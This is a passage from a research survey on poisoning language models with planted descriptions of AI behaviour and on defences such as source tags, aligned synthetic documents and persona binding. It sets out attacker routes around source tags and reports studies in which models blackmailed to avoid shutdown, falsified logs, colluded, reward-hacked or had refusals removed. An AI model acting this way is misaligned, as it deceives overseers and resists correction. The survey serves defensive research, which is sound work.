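Domain names might also help by leading the model to use less of its capacity on poor text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of invented people and models similar to GPT-2. One eighth of the training text came from useful biographies that appeared 100 times each. The rest was junk biographies from a population so large (100 million people) that each appeared well under once on average. They then estimated how many bits of information per parameter the model had stored about the people in the useful biographies.

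The junk reduced this figure by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, the figure only halved. With the token and 300 exposures instead of 100, the loss disappeared. Without the token, the figure was still three times lower after 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. The model was not told what the token meant, and the researchers conclude that a model could learn in the same way which web domains are worth learning from.

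These effects are far larger than the small gap between Krasheninnikov's two tags, but they measure stored knowledge, not belief or behaviour. The junk was junk because it never recurred, and it did not contradict the useful text. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead made the junk from just 1,000 people, so that it repeated constantly, it did not harm the useful knowledge even without a token. A model that learns to favour recurring text would probably not neglect a planted claim that an attacker repeats across a site, though this is an inference.

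### What happened in a larger model

The most relevant later test is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The standard recipe used 40,000 of these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. The researchers then varied how credible the documents looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to fictional but believable ones, and a third to nobody in particular. All three versions implanted the false claims about equally well.

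Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic in other ways. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a document's apparent credibility matters much less than whether the documents agree with each other and support the claim directly.

They also tried putting a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and had been added to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference to plausible ones. A planted description of an assistant is likely to be plausible, since the model has no strong reason to think the assistant behaves differently. Labels that instructed the model to pretend the information was true did stop training from implanting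 the belief effectively. This suggests that a label's effect depends on how it instructs the model to treat a document, as well as on whether it casts doubt on it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but they don't refute them. Slocum's fine-tuning data didn't teach the model that certain sources were wrong, which was the purpose of Krasheninnikov's first stage. It also included a very large number of documents about one claim. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so credibility may matter when there are only a few hundred.

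Models can take a source's credibility into account when they read a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information in the prompt, and the models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. But training is a different process, and a model that discounts a source in a prompt may not learn less from it in training.

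### Does a model that doubts a claim also stop acting on it?

A tag that weakens a belief may not also weaken the behaviour based on it, because what a model says when asked directly can differ from how it acts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show this difference in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models, without tags, on 1,000 statements of each of several false facts, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a choice of capital. In the game, they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

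So a model can state a falsehood almost every time and rarely act on it. Models also sometimes acted on a falsehood while still preferring the truth when asked directly. With 500 statements per fact, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and in 26 of them it still preferred the true capital when asked. The next larger model switched in 18 games and still preferred the true capital in 12 of them. A tag that made a model give the right answer about an assistant might therefore leave some of its decisions unchanged, though no one has tested this.

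Slocum and colleagues found a stronger link between belief and action. Their models consistently used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless the claims were absurd. But a model that uses the wrong oven temperature is acting on a false belief about the world. Its own character has not changed, as it would if the model became biased towards a company after reading that assistants are biased. None of these experiments measured how a source tag affects that kind of change.

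### Four ways past the tags

Even if tags weaken what a model learns from unreliable sources, an attacker with a targeted poison has several ways around them. No published experiment seems to have tried any of these with a targeted descriptive poison, but there is related evidence on each.

An attacker's most obvious way around source tags is to get the text published under a tag that the model trusts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues come close to testing this with tags that were only mostly accurate. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training data included answers that showed which definitions were true. Berglund's 92% result suggests the same. A source can earn the model's trust through thousands of accurate articles on other subjects, and a single planted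 description can then benefit from that trust. If so, tags would make the planted description more influential than it would be in a corpus without tags, but this is an inference, since neither experiment compared a trusted tag with no tags.

Tagging individual pages or authors instead of whole sites would limit how far a reputation spreads, but the model would then have less text to learn from for each tag.

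An attacker could also use a source with so little other text that the model cannot learn how reliable it is. In Krasheninnikov's two-stage experiment, the model answered direct questions about the name behind an alias better when the definitions had a completely new tag than when they had the reliable one. The researchers don't know why. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the reliable tag gave better results. This setup is closer to pretraining, where documents from all sources are mixed together, so there is only weak evidence that models trust new tags too much.

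Source tags may also work only when a model has trained on enough text from each source. In the image version of the experiment, the difference between the tags appeared only with at least 50 examples, and it grew with more. Many websites have fewer pages than that. A developer could put all small and unfamiliar sites under one shared tag, so that the model learns about them as a group. But if most of these sites are accurate, the model will learn to treat the shared tag as fairly reliable, even on a planted page. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy.

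An attacker can also hope that the assistant runs without any tag. The model then goes back to averaging over possible sources, so whatever it learned from the planted text can return. This would not remove all the protection, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked their questions without tags and still saw a difference. But other experiments suggest that a marker in the training data does not keep what follows it securely in place:

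- Slocum and colleagues began each false document with the same tag and trained the model on the text after it, but not to produce the tag. Without the tag in the prompt, the model mentioned the false fact less often in loosely related conversations, and it could hardly ever say what someone had recently taught it. It still believed the fact about as strongly.
- *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models to show an unwanted trait under a prompt that asks for it, so that they would not show it otherwise. This mostly worked, but the trait could leak into the default assistant, and models with a broadly misaligned trait still gave misaligned answers very rarely.
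- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine risky advice to prompts with a special quarantine token. Prompts that merely resembled the training prompts, for instance by mentioning a "quarantine mode", also brought out misaligned behaviour. So did many prompts that negated the original instruction, though the strength of this varied widely between training runs.

The result from Slocum and colleagues is a particular problem for developers, because a tag that hides a belief without weakening it would make poisoning harder to find in testing. Their test used facts, and the other two results involve behaviour that models learned from fine-tuning, so we can only infer that these results apply to planted descriptions.

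Training with tags may also make a model worse at working without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages. Training with information about each text's hidden structure placed before the text improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones, because the model had become worse at inferring that structure from limited context. An assistant could therefore be least able to infer which source to draw on when it receives a short, untagged question. Running the assistant with a fixed, trusted tag is the natural solution to these problems, provided that the tag still works after post-training.

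The last way for a planted document to avoid the tags is to appear in the untagged cooldown. The model can then discount it only if the text itself reveals its source. The cooldown also comes late in pretraining, when text can have an outsized effect on a base model. There is some evidence that this late text still matters during later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then put the models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The models' refusal of harmful requests eroded by different amounts during preference training, depending on whether those tokens were safety documents or ordinary web text. One pass through 219 million tokens of safety text produced most of the effect.

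An attacker would control far less text than that, and it is unclear whether the 25 or so planted documents in the earlier estimate would matter, so this route is entirely an inference. Restricting the cooldown to trusted sources would narrow this route, but it would not remove planted documents already in those sources. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's alternative is to leave the tag off a random 10% of documents throughout training. This would avoid concentrating the untagged text at the end, but about a tenth of the planted documents would still reach the model without a tag.

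## Does adding accurate descriptions of AI behaviour make a model behave better?

Unlike using source tags, adding descriptions of a well-behaved AI doesn't require a developer to know where documents come from or which sources deserve trust. In the first controlled study of this method, which involved no attacker, the added documents cut a model's rate of bad choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. OpenAI then tried the same kind of documents, also without an attacker, on a model similar to its o4-mini and found little benefit outside that test.

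### Four models with different reading about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on the ordinary corpus, and another on a corpus with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One of these models got documents describing misaligned AIs, which deceive people or seek power against their developers' wishes, and the other got documents describing aligned AIs, which don't.

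The filter was a keyword list. It removed any page that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "transformer", along with any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless text. The researchers used such a blunt filter to catch nearly everything about badly behaved AIs, and they don't recommend it for real products.

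Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions to test the models, based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents, which included news reports, research papers, lectures and film summaries, explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned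 action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model worse on this test, as TurnTrout had feared, since removing it lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. But adding good descriptions worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the rate to 4%, but after post-training, also removing the bad ones made little difference (7%, against 9% with the added documents alone).

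Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained very few descriptions of AIs in high-stakes situations. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action, recognises its appeal and decides against it. A model trained on them learns about deception, and its training data also includes many accounts of AIs refusing to deceive. This fits TurnTrout's reply to the objection that a useful model needs information about how alignment fails.

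The misaligned documents had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate by six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. But broad descriptions of bad behaviour had a much larger effect when the researchers added them late in training.

### How bad was the ordinary model?

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to chance. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The ordinary model favoured one position more than the other models did, although the researchers chose prompts that kept this bias fairly small. Part of its 45% may therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than a tendency to misbehave.

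The aligned documents might have helped partly by teaching a small model to recognise the option that people consider good. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, can already do this. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. But the small model wasn't only guessing. It chose the misaligned action 74% of the time when the researchers added the misaligned documents at the very end of training, so descriptions can change which action a model picks.

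When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, Tice's ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time after post-training. With the same instruction, Llama 2, an older open model, chose it 19% of the time. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size as Tice's, chose it only 8% of the time after its own post-training. The added documents brought a weak baseline down to roughly the level that OLMo 2 reached without them, and it is unclear how much they would have improved a model that already did well.

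### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues put every model through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations, then preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers, with some safety examples in both. Afterwards, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with aligned documents 9%. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25, but post-training alone did not come close to matching the effect of the documents.

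It also did not improve the model that had read the aligned documents. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. The researchers think this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, while the test was about AIs that deceive their developers or grab power.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout training chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the ordinary model did (21% of the time versus 34%). The next table shows that this happened only when the documents were present from the beginning. For the last column, the prompt included the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

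| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | An extra stage after midtraining | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | An extra stage after midtraining | 1% | 9% |

One possible explanation is that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training represents it more clearly, which makes the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. Tice and colleagues mention earlier work that suggests this. But part of the drop came before post-training. The model's misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain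 this. They could afford to train each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so the drop may also be due to chance.

Adding synthetic documents in an extra stage late in training had a larger immediate effect than including them throughout, and worked as well after post-training. The extra stage used one billion tokens, half of them synthetic, while including the documents throughout took 5.5 billion synthetic tokens. A developer could add this stage to an existing base model and try several versions without paying for a new pretraining run each time.

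Bad descriptions also had a larger effect when they came late in training, and this effect did survive post-training. Models trained on them only near the end finished eight or nine points worse than the ordinary model. This supports the earlier concern about text planted in a cooldown, but the experiment used half a billion tokens, or several hundred thousand documents, while an outside attacker might manage to plant a few hundred.

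### How far the effect reaches

The four base models differed very little on a questionnaire of the "big five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. The aligned documents did lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on these darker traits. Tice and colleagues conclude that documents about high-stakes AI safety may affect general personality only narrowly.

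They also tried two sets of fiction. One added a kind, steadfast AI companion to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* (5,219 stories), and the other gave a virtuous character the name of a special token (28,872 stories). Both did much worse on the test than the main documents, though the second set helped somewhat when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was that character. The researchers offer two reasons for the difference. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, so they contain fewer statements about how an AI behaves. The main documents also closely resembled the test, which may be the main reason they worked so well.

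The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they covered the same subjects as the other questions, the same model wrote them, and they had the same two-option form. All the models had also trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to learn the format. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the effect extends to new questions of this kind, but not that a model would behave better in a long conversation or while working on a task.

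The aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the effect seen earlier with insecure code, where narrowly harmful training makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others. After the financial training, the model trained on aligned documents wrote that as ruler of the world it would impose absolute censorship.

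*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar failure with a different kind of document. To stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned as it learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), the researchers trained it on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief, defended it in debate and judged its own hacking more favourably, but learning to hack still made it misaligned. Prompts that presented the hacking as aligned behaviour during training worked much better.

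The effect of the aligned documents lasted better under harmless training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models mostly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, regardless of their pretraining data.

Adding aligned documents slightly reduced the models' ability. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. Scores fell further on some benchmarks, such as a test of everyday physical reasoning, where they dropped from 66% to 55%. Misaligned documents added throughout training lowered the average to 46%, so the drop probably has little to do with the good behaviour described in the aligned documents. With one run per model, it is hard to say how much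 of this is noise.

### OpenAI's retest

OpenAI took a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

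On Tice's questions, the model trained on the aligned documents did best and the one trained on the misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models had, and they differed less from one another. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions. The harm from the misaligned documents tended to disappear during the reasoning training.

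OpenAI then ran seven chat tests that looked less like the documents. They included tests of whether a model followed the company's rules for model behaviour, deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, removed safety checks that got in its way, or blackmailed someone who was about to replace it. On five of the seven, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs and the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did about equally well. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on the blackmail test, while the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

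Both models did at least as well as the model with no extra documents on every chat test, and clearly better on two. OpenAI suggests that reading a lot about alignment, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour more efficiently in reinforcement learning. This resembles the odd result in Tice's experiment, where misaligned documents throughout training led to a better finished model. Neither study established the cause, but both give some reason to doubt that a model simply copies the average AI it reads about.

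Finally, OpenAI tested the models as agents, using tools over many steps. It looked for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on coding problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on the aligned documents did best on two tests, one about colluding with other agents and one about falsifying logs, but worst on a test about checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

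OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, that other kinds of document might work better, and that documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect. It also says such documents might make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, which could improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found an effect in the same direction on the one test they share. They differ mostly on whether the effect extends beyond that test, and Tice and colleagues could say little about this because their models were too small for realistic agent tasks. The results are compatible, since aligned documents could improve a model's answers to questions like those in the documents without improving its behaviour as an agent editing log files.

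Still, the effect was smaller in OpenAI's model even on the shared questions. That model may have had less room to improve. It also reasoned before it answered, while Tice's models gave a letter straight away. Reasoning can help a model work out which action is right, so its first inclination may matter less. This is a guess, because neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

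Post-training is another likely cause. Tice's models learned from examples and preferences, some of them about safety, while OpenAI's learned by reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that this matters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model with 26 billion parameters on documents about a set of rules, then taught it a task in which following the rules was one possible motive. The documents raised rule-following by 34% when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement learning without reasoning first.

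Reinforcement learning does not always erase what a model learned from documents, however. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate at which the model used blackmail to avoid being shut down in a test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. That training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, unlike OpenAI's mathematics and coding problems. The documents were also different, as they explained the character and reasoning that Anthropic wants the assistant to have. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also report less misbehaviour by agents after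 training on documents about a model's specification.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, whose authors include people from both Tice's group and OpenAI, tested its quarantine documents on three sizes of model from one family. At 120 billion parameters, the documents lowered misalignment outside the subject of the harmful training from 41% to 17%, but the benefit was not reliable at 30 billion or 550 billion. These results don't support the conclusion that added descriptions work on small models and fail on large ones. The researchers suspect that the method is sensitive to details of the training configuration.

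The two original studies differ in all these ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. A cleaner experiment would train one base model on a single set of documents, then put copies of it through both kinds of post-training. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since adopted the mission of finding well-aligned starting points whose effects last through reinforcement learning.

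### When later training conflicts with the descriptions

A developer who relies on added descriptions also needs to know how easily later training can override them. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive.

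When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had clearly succeeded in shaping how it generalised from ambiguous training. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The model could still recall the charter and endorsed it when asked, at about the same rate as before, so a developer who tested it only by conversation would have missed the change.

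The added documents also worked less well for rules that no later example demonstrated. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the model's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model. Many of the documents contained worked examples of AIs applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced those examples with an equal amount of plain description, the gains shrank in both models. This suggests a developer should show the assistant acting well in specific cases rather than only state that it does.

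The main experiments used one artificial setting and usually one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading companies have better methods than those they tried. Their results are a reason for caution about added descriptions but don't give a general rule for how much conflicting data is too much.

In another experiment, even unrelated training removed the benefit. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. That model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about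 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

This result looks very different from that of Tice and colleagues, where the effect survived hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless fine-tuning. The amount of text probably explains part of the difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used at least half a billion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also updated only a small set of added parameters, while Tice and colleagues trained the whole model. If good descriptions have a lasting effect only in large amounts, a developer should plan to use a large amount. This is affordable, since Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens for roughly $500.

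### Broad descriptions and no attacker

Tice's misaligned documents are the closest thing in these studies to a descriptive poison, but they were not targeted. They covered deception, power-seeking, flattery, deliberate underperformance and many other faults, with no particular beneficiary or trigger. The researchers wrote them to test whether gloomy writing about AI makes models worse, and had no reason to make the effect hard to detect or remove. No one adapted the documents to overcome the effect of those describing good AI behaviour.

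The test would also be poor at detecting a targeted poison. If a planted behaviour appeared on one question in a thousand, it would raise the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the model always chose the bad action there. The standard errors in Tice's results are mostly one or two points. A model could score as low as 1% and still favour one company on a certain kind of contract, as in the earlier example.

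The results are more encouraging for a broad poison, which only tries to make AI look bad in general. Synthetic documents making up 1% of the training tokens outweighed everything the ordinary corpus contained about AI, at least on this test. An outsider would struggle to plant nearly as much text about AI as the web already contains, so a developer could probably outweigh the planted documents too. This is an inference, because Tice and colleagues trained some models with added aligned documents and others with added misaligned documents, but report none trained with both. No published experiment seems to have measured how many good descriptions it takes to cancel a given number of planted bad ones.

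## How can the intended persona be tied to the assistant?

Descriptions of well-behaved AI help only if the model applies them to the assistant. The same corpus describes HAL 9000, and ordinary pretraining doesn't establish which of these characters the model will later play. Marks and colleagues think post-training determines this, and that the finished assistant may inherit traits the developer never chose. A safer plan might be to define one character during pretraining and then make sure that post-training selects it, a step called persona binding.

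Binding might also make planted text harmless without removing it. If the assistant took all its traits from a character that the developer had defined, and none from the web's descriptions of AI, planted descriptions would apply to a different character, and the developer would not need to outnumber them. No published experiment seems to have tested this with planted descriptions, but several have tested how well binding works without them.

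### A separate persona with its own token

Tice and colleagues, who trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models, propose a strong form of this idea. The model would train on everything on the web about AI, good and bad, but the developer would attach the assistant to a completely unrelated persona, named by a special token. A new token has no associations at first, so the model can learn its meaning only from the developer's documents.

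The first trial used the special-token stories, which did much worse than Tice's main documents but helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the character. *Special Persona Training* describes the trial's public corpus of 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, with settings such as ancient Egypt and the Great Depression. In every story, angelic beings named by the token are unfailingly helpful to humanity.

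There are also objections to the idea itself. An assistant isn't an angel, and *Special Persona Training* warns that misleading a deployed model about what it is could cause a lot of confusion. An unrelated persona also wastes the plentiful text in recent corpora about assistants that behave well. And the assistant will soon learn from its conversations that it is an AI, so the model may then draw on what it knows about AIs anyway.

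There is better evidence that a new token can acquire a meaning from documents and carry it into later training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* uses a quarantine token to mark where bad behaviour belongs. The researchers fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), then tested it without the token. The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but never trained on the documents. The difference therefore came from the documents, not the wording of the prompt. An ordinary prompt that openly asked for harmful advice during fine-tuning worked better than the token.

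### Letting the persona speak during pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a good character comment on the corpus in the first person, rather than telling the model stories about that character. They define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. Someone may be formal at work and casual with friends, but their values should be the same in both places.

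The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They ran a classifier over about 500 million web documents and selected all those it rated harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text, which came to about 10% of the documents. For each selected document, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a reflection on it as the persona, citing any articles of the constitution that seemed relevant. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

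A special assistant token precedes each reflection to mark the change of speaker. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection, but not the token. It cannot use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it still learns to continue web text in the usual way. In fine-tuning, the same token precedes the assistant's answers. This setup is meant to teach the model about the world through the document and about the assistant's values through the reflection.

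Minder and colleagues trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One had ordinary pretraining, and another learned nothing from the documents rated harmful. The other three had the same reflections in their training data, one from the start, one only in midtraining, and one at both times. All five were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations, in the same voice and with the same kind of citations.

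Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as much as pretraining one of the models. The number of GPU-hours depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being pretrained, so it would be a much smaller share of the total compute for a large model.

### What early reflections changed

The researchers wrote 678 questions to test whether a model follows the constitution without seeing it. Each question offers four actions that sound defensible, but only one complies with the constitution. After fine-tuning, the model trained with reflections from the start chose the compliant action 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Adding reflections only in midtraining made little difference.

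The next test used two-option moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. Hiding them counts as the risky choice because it is deception. The table shows by how many percentage points the model with reflections from the start did better at each of two scales.

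| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dilemmas | Reflections only in midtraining | 4 | 19 |
| Risk dilemmas | Ordinary pretraining | 2 | 18 |
| Hardest constitution questions | Reflections only in midtraining | 7 | 14 |
| Hardest constitution questions | Ordinary pretraining | 6 | 18 |

The growth is encouraging, since real assistants are far larger than either model. But the comparison covers only two scales, apparently with one training run per model. At the smaller scale there was hardly any effect on the dilemmas, with all the models choosing the risky action between 63% and 67% of the time. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two options instead of having it write out a choice, because small models tend to hedge or refuse.

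The result was reversed in one category of dilemma, where the ordinary model was the least likely to resist humans who wanted to modify it. This exception is a drawback in a defence against poisoning, because a developer who finds a planted behaviour will want to train it away.

Reflections also made the models harder to jailbreak. Here, adding them only in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from the start. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in fine-tuning.

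Minder and colleagues conclude that values have to be there from the beginning. This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, where aligned documents added at the end worked as well as documents added throughout. The results may differ because Tice's documents closely resembled the test questions, while Minder's dilemmas were new to the model. The training text may also matter, since a reflection on a random web page seldom contains anything about AI. It is therefore still unclear whether a developer needs to start early, which matters a great deal for cost.

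### What does the binding

Before fine-tuning, the reflections made little visible difference. The base model trained with reflections from the start scored 52.1% on the constitution questions, against 49.3% for the ordinary base model, and this gap could be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after. The model had learned a persona from the reflections but did not apply that persona's values by default.

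To find out what made the models express the values, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the original answers to the same prompts instead of the ones written in the persona's voice. The advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Resistance to jailbreaks also fell. For the model with reflections at both times, the average attack success rate rose from 12% to 39% across eight kinds of attack, most of which allowed five attempts per prompt. Some of this difference arose because the answers in the persona's voice are better safety training, and they helped the ordinary model too. But on the dilemmas they helped the model with early reflections much more.

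Using the special token in fine-tuning, instead of a standard chat format, had only a small effect. This is evidence against the proposal to tie the assistant to the persona with a token alone. The tie seems to come from fine-tuning on answers that sound like the persona and share its values.

In one test, for each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers deleted every fine-tuning example that cited the article, fine-tuned on the rest, and gave the model prompts that would normally call for it. The ordinary model never cited the missing article, because it had no chance to learn about it. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate. The one article it never cited was also very rare in the reflections. These citations can only have come from pretraining, so something the model had learned only about the persona reached the assistant.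 They don't show that the assistant would also act on the articles.

The voice of the reflections also mattered. In the smaller-scale experiments, third-person reflections and plain summaries scored little better on the constitution questions than ordinary pretraining did. The result was similar when the model learned from the reflections on harmful documents but not from the documents themselves. This fits the case for leaving text in the corpus, since the persona's comments apparently work better when the model also learns from the text they discuss.

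### How easily it comes undone

Minder and colleagues tried to break the binding without further training, either by replacing the chat format used in fine-tuning or by editing the model's weights to remove the internal direction most associated with refusing. Both methods destroyed the resistance to jailbreaks in every model, and the models with reflections lost the most. Answers to the constitution questions and dilemmas were less affected, especially by the change of format, and the models with early reflections still did best.

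Further training on harmless material also weakened the models' refusals. After the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests, with five attempts each, rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also got worse, though the models with early reflections kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning, equal to 5% of the new data, restored both the scores and the refusals.

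That fix takes few resources, and any developer who keeps training a finished assistant could use it. It works by reinforcing what the model learned earlier. It would probably do less against a planted behaviour that the original examples did not cover, although this is an inference.

All of this work used supervised fine-tuning. Nobody knows yet whether the persona stays tied to the assistant after reinforcement learning, for which some companies now use as much computing power as for pretraining. O'Brien, who worked on both Tice's study and the quarantine token, describes a related aim, which is to make good personas robust when later training accidentally favours bad ones. The results so far are modest, and O'Brien does not think the approach is ready for real products.

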